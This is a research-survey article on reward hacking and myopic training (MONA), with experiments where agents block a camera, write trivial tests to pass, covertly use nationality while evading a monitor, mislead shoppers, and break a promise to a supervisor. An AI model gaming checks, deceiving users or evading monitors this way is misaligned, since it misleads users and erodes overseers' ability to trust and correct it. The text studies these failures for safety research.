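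A third way to narrow the gap is to restrict the planner instead of the policy network. The planning method LOOP keeps its search close to what the policy network would do. Lin and colleagues argue that this limits exploration and note that LOOP did not match the original TD-MPC, whose planner is free to try other actions.

That argument has less force when the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot explore anyway. Hu and Xu (2026) studied such an agent in *VPFlow*, using 30 data sets in which simulated robots must reach a given goal. The agent's policy network turns a list of random numbers into a short sequence of actions, and training keeps these actions close to recorded ones. The planner searches over the random numbers, so it considers only plans that the policy network could propose. Its score also adds up the predicted gains in value at each step, so it is another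 form of blending across depths.

Without any search, the agent reached 28.0 percent of its goals. Searching over actions directly with the cross-entropy method lowered this to 10.0 percent. The same method reached 40.2 percent when applied to the random numbers, and a search method that Hu and Xu designed for the purpose reached 52.1 percent. On the three data sets where they varied the length of this restricted search, more iterations generally raised success. Because the first two searches used the same method, the difference between 10.0 and 40.2 percent comes from what was searched. Hu and Xu attribute the failure of direct search to the planner exploiting the predicted values of actions unlike those in the data. However, the restriction also prevents the planner from finding good actions that its policy network would never produce.

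### Errors that every estimate shares

Taking the lowest estimate or penalizing disagreement works only if the networks make different mistakes. If they all overrate a state by the same amount, the lowest estimate is as wrong as the average and the disagreement is zero.

Take again the example with 1,000 plans, in which 900 end in familiar states worth 10 and 100 in unfamiliar states worth 5. A planner with one value network chose an unfamiliar plan 99 percent of the time. Suppose that it now has ten networks, each as inaccurate as before, and that some fraction of the error variance is common to all ten. Errors still differ independently from plan to plan. The chance of choosing an unfamiliar plan is then approximately:

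| Share of the error variance common to all ten networks | Average of the ten | Lowest of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | under 0.1% | practically 0% |
| Half | 85% | 8% |
| All | 99% | 99% |

When the networks share half of their error variance, averaging their estimates gives little protection against overestimated values, but taking the minimum still works well. Neither method helps when the networks share all of their error.

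The members of a real ensemble have a lot in common. MRS.Q's ten value networks learn from the same data and use the same target, so an error in the target affects all of them. EfficientTDMPC's four dynamics networks train on the same recordings and share an encoder and a reward network. EfficientTDMPC computes its penalty as if its eight estimates were independent, although several of them use the same dynamics or value network. Evers and colleagues acknowledge that this understates the true uncertainty.

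Faulty data can give every value network the same error. In the Wall task that Tian and colleagues studied, the recorded positions did not match the images. Every network trained on those recordings would learn the same inconsistency, and a planner could exploit it without making the networks disagree. The same is true when the environment changes and every value network is equally out of date.

Correcting an error that the ensemble's members share requires information from outside the ensemble, such as repaired data or a visit to the overrated state. Evers gives this as a reason to let the planner act on its errors during training. An agent that learns only from fixed recordings cannot correct its errors by acting on them.

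## Overseer approval used as the value at the end of the horizon

An overseer can also estimate the value of what lies beyond the horizon. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train agents over a short horizon and base the reward for each action partly on an overseer's forecast of how much the action improves future prospects. The paper calls this forecast approval. The overseer may be a person, a team or another AI system.

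The aim is to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through behavior that its designer would reject. In the robot tasks of earlier sections, the rewards within the horizon were usually correct and the terminal value was in doubt. Here the designer doubts the rewards, and relies on the overseer's forecast to keep the agent from pursuing them through long, unexpected sequences of actions.

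### Approval in place of outcomes

Paul Christiano proposed the underlying idea in 2014. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh, after long consideration, would rate each possible action, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. No other procedure produces actions that Hugh would rate more highly. Arthur may still fall short of the best possible agent, because some actions have results that Hugh would welcome but cannot foresee.

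Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive much later. If an agent spends five steps disabling a safety check and then collects rewards it should not get, training reinforces all five steps. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, meaning that the high return requires at least two steps.

MONA reinforces an action only for its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Disabling the check earns no immediate reward, so training reinforces it only if the overseer thinks it is useful. The overseer does not have to recognize the hack, as long as the first steps toward it look less useful than ordinary work.

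### The two objectives side by side

In its basic form, MONA trains the agent to choose the action that maximizes $r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$, where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. A longer version counts the rewards of $M$ steps, the optimization horizon. The planner's objective and MONA's are then

$$\text{planner:}\quad \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H \hat V(s_H), \qquad\qquad \text{MONA:}\quad \sum_{t=0}^{M-1}\gamma^t r^I_t + r^A(s_{M-1},a_{M-1}).$$

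(The paper's formula attaches the approval to the following action. The version here reduces to the basic form when $M = 1$.)

| Planning | MONA |
|---|---|
| Lookahead depth $H$ | Optimization horizon $M$ |
| Rewards in the simulation | Rewards in training |
| Discounted terminal value of the last state | Approval of the last action |
| Search before every action | Training over many episodes |
| End states that $\hat V$ overrates | Actions that the overseer overrates |

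The one-step version also matches the method of Cheng and colleagues with $\lambda = 0$, with approval in place of the guessed value.

Approval can equal a terminal value even when the overseer gives it at every step. Suppose that the overseer assigns each state a value $U(s)$, approves of each action by the amount it improves this value, and does not discount. The approvals over $M$ steps then add up to

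$$\sum_{t=0}^{M-1}\big[U(s_{t+1})-U(s_t)\big] = U(s_M)-U(s_0).$$

Since $U(s_0)$ is the same for every plan, only the final state's value affects the choice. If the overseer instead awarded the full $U(s_{t+1})$ at every step, an agent with a longer horizon could be rewarded repeatedly for the same forecast by staying near the goal without reaching it.

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about one-step training when the approval is the value of the next state under a fixed policy. If that policy is optimal, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it is only a competent expert's policy, MONA's policy earns at least as much reward as the expert's from every state. However, both results count all measured reward, including any the designer should not have offered. If the best policy under that reward is a hack, training on exact forecasts of its value would teach the agent to hack, even with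 $M = 1$. So although a planner benefits from the most accurate terminal value available, MONA needs a forecast that leaves out what the agent could gain by hacking.

The two objectives differ in three other ways. First, training does not exactly maximize its objective, because it reinforces only behavior the agent has tried. An overrated action therefore does harm only if the agent tries it, and one tried early can become a habit.

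Second, the overseer judges an action as well as a state. Two plans that end in the same state get the same terminal value, but an overseer can reject one of them because of its method, or ask the agent to explain the method before deciding.

Third, the agent can influence the judgment, because a human overseer reads what the agent writes and may be persuaded by it. A value network's output for a given state changes only with further training.

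### Blocking a camera in a small grid

The clearest test of the correspondence is Camera Dropbox, a grid puzzle based on a 2015 design by Stuart Armstrong. An agent moves around a 4-by-4 board and can push two boxes. The designer wants it to push one box into a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera watches the hole from the other end of the bottom row and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 per step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps.

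The flaw is that the agent can push a box in front of the camera. The episode then doesn't end when a box goes in, so the agent can push in both and earn almost twice as much.

To simulate an overseer, Farquhar and colleagues first computed the best policy under a corrected reward, which gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box. They used this policy's value function as the approval. David Lindner, a co-author, explained in an interview with Filan (2025) that these values are calculated from the flawed reward the agent receives. They still include nothing for a second box, because the policy would never push one in.

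A made-up case shows how the horizon matters. Suppose that the intended route takes 4 steps. The alternative is to block the camera, push in one box at step 7 and the other at step 11. If the overseer's forecast counts once, at the end of the horizon, the two courses score as follows:

| Optimization horizon | Intended route | Blocking the camera |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | at most 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.96 | at most 0.92 |
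| 11 | 0.96 | 1.89 |

At horizons of 5 and 8, the second reward lies beyond the horizon and the forecast does not include it. At a horizon of 11, the second reward is part of the return that training maximizes, and the overseer's opinion no longer matters.

Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues followed this pattern. They varied $M$ from 1 to 50 and used value iteration, which computes the best action in every state exactly and so removes the difference between training and exact maximization. With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended at a horizon of 1. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack needed fewer steps and eventually from all of them.

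The researchers also added random noise to the approval. The noisier it was, the longer the horizon the agent needed to complete the task, because getting one step closer to finishing improves an accurate forecast by only about 0.01, while the noise in one version had a standard deviation of 0.9. A longer horizon helps the agent by bringing the real reward of 1 within the steps it plans over.

Noise therefore narrows the range of safe horizons by raising its lower limit. Lindner told Filan that the upper limit hardly changes, because it depends on how many steps the hack takes. Lindner recalled that in one noisy version, horizons from roughly 5 to 15 still gave good behavior. Choosing a planner's depth involves a similar compromise, but here looking too far ahead is dangerous because the reward is flawed, rather than the model.

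Without the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval. A forecast of zero, like a terminal value of zero, cannot draw the agent toward an overrated state.

In a variant with four partly transparent boxes, blocking the camera required one, two or three boxes, depending on the setup. The more boxes were required, the longer the horizon could be without hacking. To use this result, a designer would have to know the length of the shortest hack, which nobody knows in a real task.

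Random noise is also a mild kind of error because it is unlikely to favor every step of a particular hack, whereas a consistent bias might. Lindner expected most biases to make the overseer less helpful without rewarding preparations for a hack, but called the question open.

The researchers repeated the comparison with neural networks and PPO, a standard training algorithm, running each method ten times. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from the released data. Agents under ordinary training hacked 91.5 percent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 percent of the time. Under MONA, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 percent.

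To test whether MONA's agents avoided the hack only because they never discovered it, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training removed the habit and taught the intended behavior in about as many steps as training from scratch. They plotted the best of three runs, but all three had the same qualitative result. The change in incentives was therefore enough to remove a hack that the agent already knew.

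### Tests that the agent writes for itself

In a second experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for a problem, each with an input and the correct output. It then wrote a program, which the researchers scored on those tests. This set-up represents a situation where the designer depends on the agent for part of the evaluation.

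Another copy of the model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but was not told to consider how thoroughly they covered the problem. This rating counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program, which was the fraction of tests it passed minus 0.002 per character. The researchers told the agent to act as a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

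Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in how they reinforced the tests. MONA reinforced the tests only for their own rating, which served as the approval, while ordinary training also reinforced them for the reward that the program earned later.

| | Measured return | Score on thorough hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Higher | Lower |
| MONA | Lower | Higher |

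Farquhar and colleagues plot these scores over ten runs of each method but do not give final numbers. Their transcripts show how the two measures diverged. After about 500 training steps, the agent under ordinary training answered a sorting problem with ten copies of one test, a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. MONA's agent called Python's sorting function. The first agent's program was wrong but passed all ten of its tests, and because it was eight characters shorter than MONA's, its length penalty was 0.016 smaller. Later in training, the first agent usually wrote one test ten times and a program that returned a constant.

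MONA's success here depended partly on the rater. An easy test can be correct, so a rater that scored only correctness would give the agent no reason to write better tests. Lindner suspected that the rating model gave slightly higher scores to thorough tests despite its instructions, and said the team had not tried rating on correctness alone. Filan suggested that MONA may prevent hacking only when preparing a hack reduces the agent's immediate reward or when the agent is unlikely to prepare one from the start. Lindner answered that preparations for a hack usually look odd to a person, so an overseer would tend to rate them slightly lower.

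MONA also does not prevent some cheating. In the second step, an agent could write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the stored answer. This hack takes a single step, and only the length penalty discouraged it.

### Loan decisions that should ignore nationality

The third experiment asked the same language model to summarize a loan application and then to accept or reject it using only the summary. The agent was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any summary that mentioned it. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most about 0.4.

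Under ordinary training, the agent scored well above this limit while the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the agent's performance fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. MONA's agent scored close to 0.4, and the same change had no effect on it. The researchers ran each method five times.

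The result provides little evidence about how useful the monitor's judgment is. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, and the outcome was qualitatively the same. The shorter horizon seems to explain most of the result.

### Why simulated outcomes brought the hacking back

An overseer might try to improve the forecasts by finding out what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. They still trained the summarizing step with a one-step horizon, but the decisions depended on nationality again.

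The reason is that the approval now contained the flawed reward. If $\mu$ is the frozen model's policy, the agent's objective becomes

$$r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\text{later measured rewards}\big] = Q^\mu(s,a),$$

which is the full measured return of taking action $a$ and leaving the rest to the frozen model. The one-step horizon removes any reason to cooperate with the agent's own later decisions. It leaves a reason to steer the frozen model, and the agent learned to do that.

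The simulated overseer in Camera Dropbox also used the value of a fixed policy under a flawed reward, but it worked there because the fixed policy would not complete a hack that the agent had prepared. The expert in the grid would never push in the second box, so its value includes no reward for blocking the camera, whereas the frozen loan model could complete the hack by accident.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of constructing approval, roughly in order of decreasing safety:

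| Source of the approval | Hacks it may reward |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how well they could finish the task themselves | Very few, but the agent is limited to plans the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Those whose first steps look useful to the overseer |
| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | Those that the forecasters foresee but do not report as hacks |
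| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | Those that the overseer might complete by accident |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Nearly all that work in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | All that ordinary training rewards |

The third row shows how a more accurate forecast can lead the overseer to approve of a hack without knowing about it. Traders who noticed that a loan summary revealed the nationality would correctly predict a high reward, but their price would not show the overseer why the reward was high. In the interview, Filan observed that an overseer is safe with either very little foresight or a great deal. An overseer who does not foresee the reward has no reason to approve of the preparation, and one who foresees both the reward and how the agent would get it can object. The danger comes from an overseer who can predict the reward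 but not the method. Lindner agreed, but thought this combination was uncommon outside cases like prediction markets.

Practical overseers will often be learned models, and Heath began testing some in Camera Dropbox. One classifier estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behavior, another estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack, and the difference was the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked but completed the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails most of the time has little opportunity to hack. These runs therefore don't show whether the overseer was safe or just uninformative.

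### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues state MONA's effect as a theorem about causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could do better by controlling that variable directly. According to an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, such an incentive requires a chain of arrows from the agent's action, through the variable, to something the agent is trained to maximize.

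In ordinary training, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and every state affects a reward that counts. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under one-step MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control only these two and the state that the action directly affects.

The approval itself is on that list, so the agent still has an incentive to make its actions look good to the overseer. The theorem also assumes that later states do not affect the approval. If the overseer waits to see what happens before judging, this assumption fails and the agent again has an incentive to control later states.

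When the horizon is longer than one step, rewards beyond it can affect the agent's choices indirectly. They shape how training will make the agent act at later steps, and those actions affect rewards within the current horizon. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect influence to be less harmful than optimizing the later rewards directly, but say its effects are hard to predict.

Nor does the theorem guarantee good behavior. It describes what training rewards, while an agent may also hack by accident or because of goals it acquired in some other way. The paper includes a small example of how luck can matter. An agent chooses once between two paths of three steps:

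| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent with a horizon of one step takes the upper path and gets a return of 91. With a horizon of two, it compares −9 for the upper path with 9 for the lower, takes the lower path and gets a return of −91. With a horizon of three, it takes the upper path again. A longer horizon therefore does not always improve return. An agent may likewise end up carrying out a hack longer than its horizon if the first steps happen to give high reward, so a horizon of $M$ is not guaranteed to rule out all hacks longer than $M$ steps.

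### The cost in performance

An agent that learns only strategies its overseer can appreciate will miss some excellent ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled experts, who later judged it brilliant. An overseer who could not foresee its benefits would not have approved of it in training.

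Filan thought the example was less damaging than it sounds. Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, even though they would not have played it. Strong players can make sense of other surprising moves by Go programs after about ten moves of analysis, in a game that typically lasts around 200. Lindner made the same point about research, saying that it is often easier to recognize a good proposal than to come up with one.

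No one knows how far such an agent could surpass its overseer. The theorem about expert policies guarantees only that the agent does no worse, and the theorem covers a single round of improvement on a fixed expert, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning repeats such rounds many times. Filan proposed measuring the gap by training a Go program with a strong amateur's value function as its approval.

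The designer can also give the agent more freedom by making each step larger. An agent might work on a research task for an hour before an overseer judges its approach, instead of working for a day and being rewarded for the result. Lindner recommended the largest step within which the agent could not do catastrophic or irreversible harm. Collecting the judgments would be expensive, but early feedback can help the agent find good strategies sooner.

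Farquhar and colleagues saw no need to accept these drawbacks for the systems of early 2025 and recommended closer monitoring instead. They proposed MONA for agents whose hacks people can no longer reliably detect.

### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo argued against short-horizon training in 2020, before MONA existed. His first objection was that approving the right actions in advance is harder than rewarding a good result, because the supervisor has to understand why the actions will work rather than just recognize the result when it appears. Training AlphaGo with advance approval would have required a supervisor who already understood the advantages of its moves.

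Ngo's second objection is that approval and reward are interchangeable in theory. Take any approval function $A(s,a)$ and define the reward

$$R(s,a,s') = A(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} A(s',a').$$

The best achievable long-term return after action $a$ in state $s$ then equals $A(s,a)$. An agent trained on $R$ over a long horizon and an agent trained on $A$ one step at a time therefore have the same best policy. If finding that policy takes long-term planning, either agent may learn to plan, so a short training horizon does not guarantee short-sighted thinking.

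The equivalence is correct, but it assumes that an approval function already exists. In practice, people have to specify the signal, and it matters which one they can specify with less dangerous mistakes. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. An overseer who judged each action would not have approved of another circle. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state that wrongly gives a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100 to an agent trained on the full return, but only 1 to an agent trained one step at a time.

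This reply works best for isolated mistakes. If the overseer approves of actions because they lead toward a future state it overrates, it will give too much approval to every step on the way there. The agent then heads for that state much as a planner would.

Ngo also doubted that short-horizon training would prevent tampering, arguing that an agent is unlikely to find a way to alter its own reward by accident. An agent that does so probably intended to, and the intention is the real problem. The MONA experiments count against the claim that accidental discovery is unlikely, because ordinary training gradually taught agents to block a camera and to write worthless tests without any prior plan. But the researchers designed these tasks to make hacking easy to find, so Ngo's argument may still hold where tampering is difficult.

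The objection most relevant to terminal values concerns manipulation. Suppose an AI system writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. The supervisor judges the first paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. If the imagined book is detailed enough, it may persuade the supervisor, who then approves of the paragraph that leads to it. Ngo argued that an imagined future too vague to persuade anyone is probably also too vague for judging plans that depend on fine detail, such as the design of a rocket.

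When Filan raised the novel example, Lindner accepted that a manipulative policy could be the best one under MONA's objective. But he said training would be unlikely to find it, because each small change toward it would have to look good to the overseer. Filan then imagined an AI system that designs chemicals and happens to make one that leaves people slightly intoxicated and easier to please. An overseer who foresees being pleased might approve, and training would favor slightly stronger versions each time. Lindner could not rule this out, and attributed the problem to approval that depends too closely on the predicted outcome. He added that an overseer who sees the forecast before taking the chemical is more likely to become suspicious than one who gives a reward afterwards.

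## Exploiting an overseer's forecast within the permitted horizon

With an optimization horizon of one step, training no longer rewards an agent for setting up a later hack. It still rewards the single action, answer or plan that the overseer rates most highly, and the overseer can be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues call exploiting such errors single-step reward hacking and state that MONA does not solve it. One example is sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they already believe instead of what is true. A single flattering reply gets the high rating, so shortening the horizon does not prevent it.

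Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones, as long as designers keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately. But they add that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer judges it can make single-step hacking more likely.

### A one-step example

Suppose that an assistant drafts several answers to a question and submits the one with the highest approval. This procedure is known as best-of-N selection, where N is the number of drafts. The drafts are of three types:

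| Type of answer | Share of drafts | Approval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79% | 5 | 5 |
| Good | 20% | 8 | 8 |
| Misleading | 1% | 10 | 2 |

The overseer rates 99 percent of drafts exactly right. As the number of drafts grows, the averages for the submitted answer are:

| Drafts | Chance of a misleading answer | Approval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 4% | 6.9 | 6.6 |
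| 11 | 10% | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| 30 | 26% | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.3 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Approval keeps rising with the number of drafts, while the true value peaks at 11. With 52 drafts or more, the assistant would do better to submit one at random. Training can have the same effect without any drafting, because each update makes highly approved answers more common. Once the agent has tried a misleading answer, training reinforces it more than any other type.

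Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general formula for this curve. Rank all possible answers by approval on a scale $u$ from 0 to 1, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true value of answers at rank $u$. The expected true value of the best of $N$ is then

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

In the example, $Q$ is 5 up to rank 0.79, 8 from there to 0.99, and 2 above that. As $N$ grows, the factor $Nu^{N-1}$ puts more weight on the top ranks. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1 percent almost half the time. Gui and colleagues prove that $V$ can fall only if $Q$ falls somewhere. A fault confined to the top 1 percent has little effect until $N$ approaches 100, so a test with ten candidates could easily miss it.

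### Which forecasting errors make more search harmful

Because of the optimizer's curse, the overseer will tend to overrate the winner, but the winner may still be the best choice. Gui and colleagues work out when it is not the best choice. They assume that true values lie within a fixed range and, in the first three cases, that the errors do not depend on the true value.

| Errors in the forecast | True value of the winner as candidates increase |
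|---|---|
| Normally distributed | Keeps rising |
| Laplace distribution, with more large errors | Rises, then levels off |
| Heavy tails, with occasional huge errors | Eventually returns to that of a random answer |
| Normal, but largest for bad answers | Can end below that of a random answer |

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, examine a similar case in which every answer is either correct or incorrect. Correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and incorrect ones have mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

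$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

candidates. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, $n^\star$ is about 7 if the means differ by 2 and about 90 if they differ by 3. This is an approximate scale and not the exact number of candidates that maximizes accuracy.

### Language models searching against verifiers

Mathematics problems allow a direct test, because researchers can compare a verifier's scores with the known answers. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) used two 7-billion-parameter language models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. The model wrote several versions of the next step of a solution, a learned verifier scored them, and the search continued from those with the highest scores. One of the two verifiers estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to a correct answer, so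 its score is a terminal value. The other judged whether each step was correct.

The researchers compared this search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes whole solutions independently. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. The table shows the difference in coverage, in percentage points, between search and repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath on MATH, a set of competition problems.

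| Difficulty | Value verifier, 1 solution | Value verifier, 32 solutions | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Search helped when the model could produce only one solution but hurt when it could produce 32. It hurt more on hard problems, the ones search is supposed to help with. In 77 to 89 percent of the failures with the value verifier, the model had written usable partial solutions at every step, but the verifier discarded all of them at some step.

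Coverage under search generally kept rising with more solutions, though more slowly than under repeated sampling, so these results do not show that accuracy falls as search grows. Coverage for repeated sampling also includes correct solutions that someone still has to identify. However, when Yu and colleagues kept the number of finished solutions fixed and gave the verifier more candidate steps to choose from, coverage did not improve and sometimes fell.

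Gui and colleagues tested whether accuracy itself declines as reward models choose from more answers. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics sets, and four reward models picked the best. When the reward models were given both question and answer, accuracy showed no statistically supported decline up to 256 candidates. The only clear decline occurred when a reward model called Tulu was given only the answers to competition problems. Accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. In public data on 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per problem, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation.

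More search is therefore not always harmful, but average accuracy is a poor guide to when it is. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and the chosen answer is worth 0.74 on average. The same judge can still look accurate across a data set if it distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested language models as judges of research agents. The judges were less accurate when they had to pick out the sound piece of work alongside four to seven flawed alternatives than when they compared it with one alternative at a time.

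*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. As the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favored actions whose predicted scores were too high.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

An overseer could avoid some forecasting errors by waiting to see what happens. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this with chatbots that give shopping advice. Each simulated customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product that did not meet the requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so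 the maximum was 1.

Usually, chatbot developers collect ratings right after the conversation, when the customer has to predict how the purchase will turn out. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), a language model first simulates the purchase and its result, and the rating follows. Another use of the same language model stood in for the human rater. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for the shopping task. These are the results for the chatbot Llama-2-7B, trained with PPO:

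| Training signal | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Rating after an outcome simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Rating after an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings left customers very satisfied, though they would have been better off buying nothing. In one conversation, it said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the products had it.

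Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways, this time with Llama-3-8B as the base model and a different training algorithm.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

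Participants gave the two chatbots almost the same immediate ratings, although one was far more useful. They noticed the difference only after they learned whether the product met their requirement.

The theory in *RLHS* resembles the case for deeper lookahead. If the rater sees $n$ steps of the outcome, the error in comparing the long-term utility of two policies is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{n+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

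where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 99 for a rater who sees no further steps and about 36 for one who sees 100.

### The dispute over hindsight

Farquhar and colleagues accept that *RLHS* addresses sycophancy, but they warn that feedback based on outcomes can bring back multi-step reward hacking, as it did in their loan experiment. For future superhuman systems, they think it is safer to keep using forecasts and deal with single-step hacks in other ways. They suggest scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people evaluate work too complex to judge unaided, but they acknowledge that all existing proposals are only partly effective.

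The two experiments tested different weaknesses. In the shopping task, the forecast was unreliable but the outcome measure was sound, since a television either has 8K resolution or does not. Seeing the outcome therefore improved the training signal. In the loan task, seeing the outcome corrupted the signal, because the outcome measure rewarded decisions based on nationality. The shopping task also ended with a single purchase, so the chatbot had no later steps in which to exploit a flawed measure. *RLHS* therefore doesn't refute the warning about multi-step hacking.

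The loan task doesn't show that forecasts are safe. If the shoppers had been MONA's overseers, their approval would have been much the same as the immediate ratings that led to a utility of −0.71. A better overseer would need a way to check the chatbot's claims.

A chatbot can exploit errors that the simulator already has, just as a planner exploits errors in its model. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that a certain cheap laptop will satisfy almost every buyer. A chatbot that recommends this laptop to everyone will get high ratings without influencing the simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulated outcomes do little harm because the simulator does not see the conversation, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort its predictions. That argument does not rule out exploiting existing errors.

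An overseer could also learn from past outcomes and then give approval in advance. This would correct honest mistakes, but if the outcome measure is flawed, the overseer would learn to predict the flawed reward. The prediction market that Farquhar and colleagues list has the same weakness.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

In the example with drafts, only 1 percent of answers were misleading, because the assistant was not trying to mislead. An agent that knows what its overseer overrates could produce misleading answers deliberately. If these made up 20 percent of drafts, 59 percent of four-draft sets would include at least one, compared with 4 percent at the original rate.

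Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured reward-seeking, the degree to which a model bases its behavior on its beliefs about what the grader (whatever scores its work) rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes the study in full, and OpenAI published a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, in July 2026. Trying to please the grader and trying to help the user lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards helpfulness, so the researchers had to find a way to tell the two apart.

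They did this by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred another, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. If each copy adopts the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

The researchers applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points during one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The versions differed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader.

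Another test put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents said | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

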